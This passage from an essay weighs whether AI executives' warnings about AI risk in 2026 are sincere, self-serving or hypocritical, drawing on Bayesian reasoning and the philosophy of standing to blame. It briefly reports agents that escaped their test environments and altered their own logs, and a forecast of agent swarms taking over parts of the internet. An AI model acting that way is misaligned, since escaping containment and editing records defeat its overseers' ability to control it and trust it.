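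By 2026 critics were making similar charges against the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in June that they had filed preliminary papers to go public, and Marcus said their talk of a slowdown came off as "pre-IPO marketing", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. The analyst Harrison Rolfes suggests in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát* that a reputation for safety could help the large companies with investors and against smaller rivals.

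The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* rejects three separate charges as "clearly false": that AI companies warn about AI in order to advertise its power, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors. It argues that academics with nothing to sell are also worried, and that company heads such as Dario Amodei were worried before they had companies. Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026.

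This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that the companies did not invent it, but weaker evidence about how they use it, since a marketing department can exploit a founder's sincere fear. The post also treats Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, although he worked for Google until shortly before he went public. People who don't warn about AI have financial interests too. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Jensen Huang, who thinks there have been too many warnings, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

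Each charge would need its own evidence. To show that the warnings are meant to distract, critics could look for internal messages planning a speech to draw attention away from a recall, or check whether Musk issued more warnings in the weeks after bad news about Tesla. His first warnings came in 2014, well before Joshua Brown's death. The warnings of September 2026 don't fit this charge well, because they drew attention to the companies' own failures. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited agents that escaped their test environments and altered their own logs, as ConsumerAffairs reports. To show that the warnings are advertising, critics would need evidence that they attract investors or customers and that the companies expected them to. They may not, since a company that says its product may need to be paused is also telling investors that its revenue may stop.

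The charge about competitors is the best supported. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, says the companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves, and aren't asking for more government oversight. Rules written that way could favour those companies, which is a reason to have someone else write them, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

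A warning that benefits the speaker is weaker evidence than one that doesn't, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious, so the odds are 1 to 9. A company would warn you with a probability of 80% if the danger were serious and, having nothing to gain from a false alarm, 10% if it were not. After a warning your odds become:

1/9 × 0.8/0.1 = 8/9, a probability of about 47%

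If alarm is good for business, the company might warn you with a probability of 40% even when the danger is slight:

1/9 × 0.8/0.4 = 2/9, a probability of about 18%

A self-interested warning is still evidence of danger, though much weaker evidence than a disinterested one. It would be no evidence at all only if the company were just as likely to give it whether or not the danger was real.

### What a hypocrite may still say

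Pinker's word "hypocritically" raises a separate problem, because a sincere person can also be a hypocrite. Suppose the owner of a factory that leaks solvent into a river tells the villagers downstream not to drink the water. They should listen, especially since he knows what his factory is leaking. But if he scolds the owner of another factory for polluting the same river, that owner can fairly ask what right he has to complain.

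Philosophers call this a lack of standing to blame. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), G. A. Cohen says that someone who asks a critic "Where do you get off criticizing me for that?" is denying the critic's right to make the criticism, not its soundness.

Philosophers disagree about why he lacks that right. R. Jay Wallace thinks a hypocrite treats his own interest in avoiding blame as more important than other people's, which violates their equal standing. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller agree that this is unfair and say that the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for breaking the same norm. Ori Herstein thinks a hypocrite who rebukes someone still gives her an instruction, but she may ignore it without considering its merits. But if the other factory really is poisoning the river, its owner still has the same reason to stop.

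Matt King comes closest to the responsibility claim. He thinks people should generally attend to acting rightly before they attend to others' faults, so a hypocrite is attending to the wrong thing. But King's principle is about finding fault. Musk needed no special standing to tell the governors in 2017 that AI was dangerous, because he was describing a danger. When he accuses a rival of recklessness, the rival can point to xAI or Tesla. Calling for a rule that binds everyone falls somewhere between warning and accusing. It isn't hypocritical if the speaker would obey the rule, even if he isn't willing to follow it alone.

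Some philosophers doubt that we should ever dismiss critics for being hypocrites, and accusing a critic of hypocrisy can be a way to avoid the criticism. For example, a car company could answer every complaint about its bad brakes by listing the complainer's own faults, but that would not fix the brakes.

Inconsistency can be evidence about whether a warning is true, but only indirectly. If a man says the ice is too thin and then walks out on it, you may suspect he doesn't believe what he says. You would suspect it less if you learned that he was racing rivals to the other side for a large prize.

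### When the speaker's own product is the danger

The heads of AI companies were in roughly that position in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow improvements in its most capable systems when safeguards can't keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now thought that within six to twelve months, AI without enough safeguards could direct swarms of agents able to take over large parts of the internet. He argued that one or two extra years before AI reached what he called "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially.

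Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and again promoted his own idea that competitors should examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-wide standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies backing Amodei had yet named a model it would delay as part of the initiative, although each controlled its own release dates. Anthropic had, however, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Vance, the US vice president, said the requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

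AI company leaders' responsibility for their own products is no reason to stop warning about AI risk, because that risk comes from their products. A carmaker that discovers a fault in its brakes has to tell its customers, and an AI company that thinks its systems may escape control has at least as strong a duty to tell the public. Saying nothing would be worse than only giving a warning, but a warning alone isn't enough. A leader who believes his own warning also has to change what his company builds, how it tests and when it releases.

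The usual excuse is that a rival would build the same thing. In June Anthropic proposed a worldwide pause, but only if no competitor used it to get ahead. The duty not to harm weakens this excuse. Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin who shoots a man while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to shoot if the first hesitates. The first assassin still killed the man, even though the victim would have died anyway.

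Unlike the assassin, AI companies don't want anyone to die, and some believe that the danger would be greater without them. If a careful company lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% by staying in the race, it makes everyone safer, just as driving software can protect every pedestrian. But if it speeds up the race and raises the chance to 12%, it imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. The company has a strong financial incentive to believe that it lowers the risk, which is a good reason to let outsiders check.

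Cohen thought that people lose standing to condemn a wrong when they are involved in it, for instance because they left the wrongdoer no reasonable alternative. An AI company that keeps releasing more capable models, and so pushes its rivals to hurry, is in a poor position to condemn them for hurrying. It can still tell them that the AI race is dangerous and offer to slow down first.

The claim that leaders must fix their own products first once seemed to be a reason for Musk to set AI risk aside, but now it is a reason for him to address it. He still has to see that Tesla fixes its driving software. But xAI is also his company, so if its models could do what he fears, he has to prevent that as part of fixing his own products.
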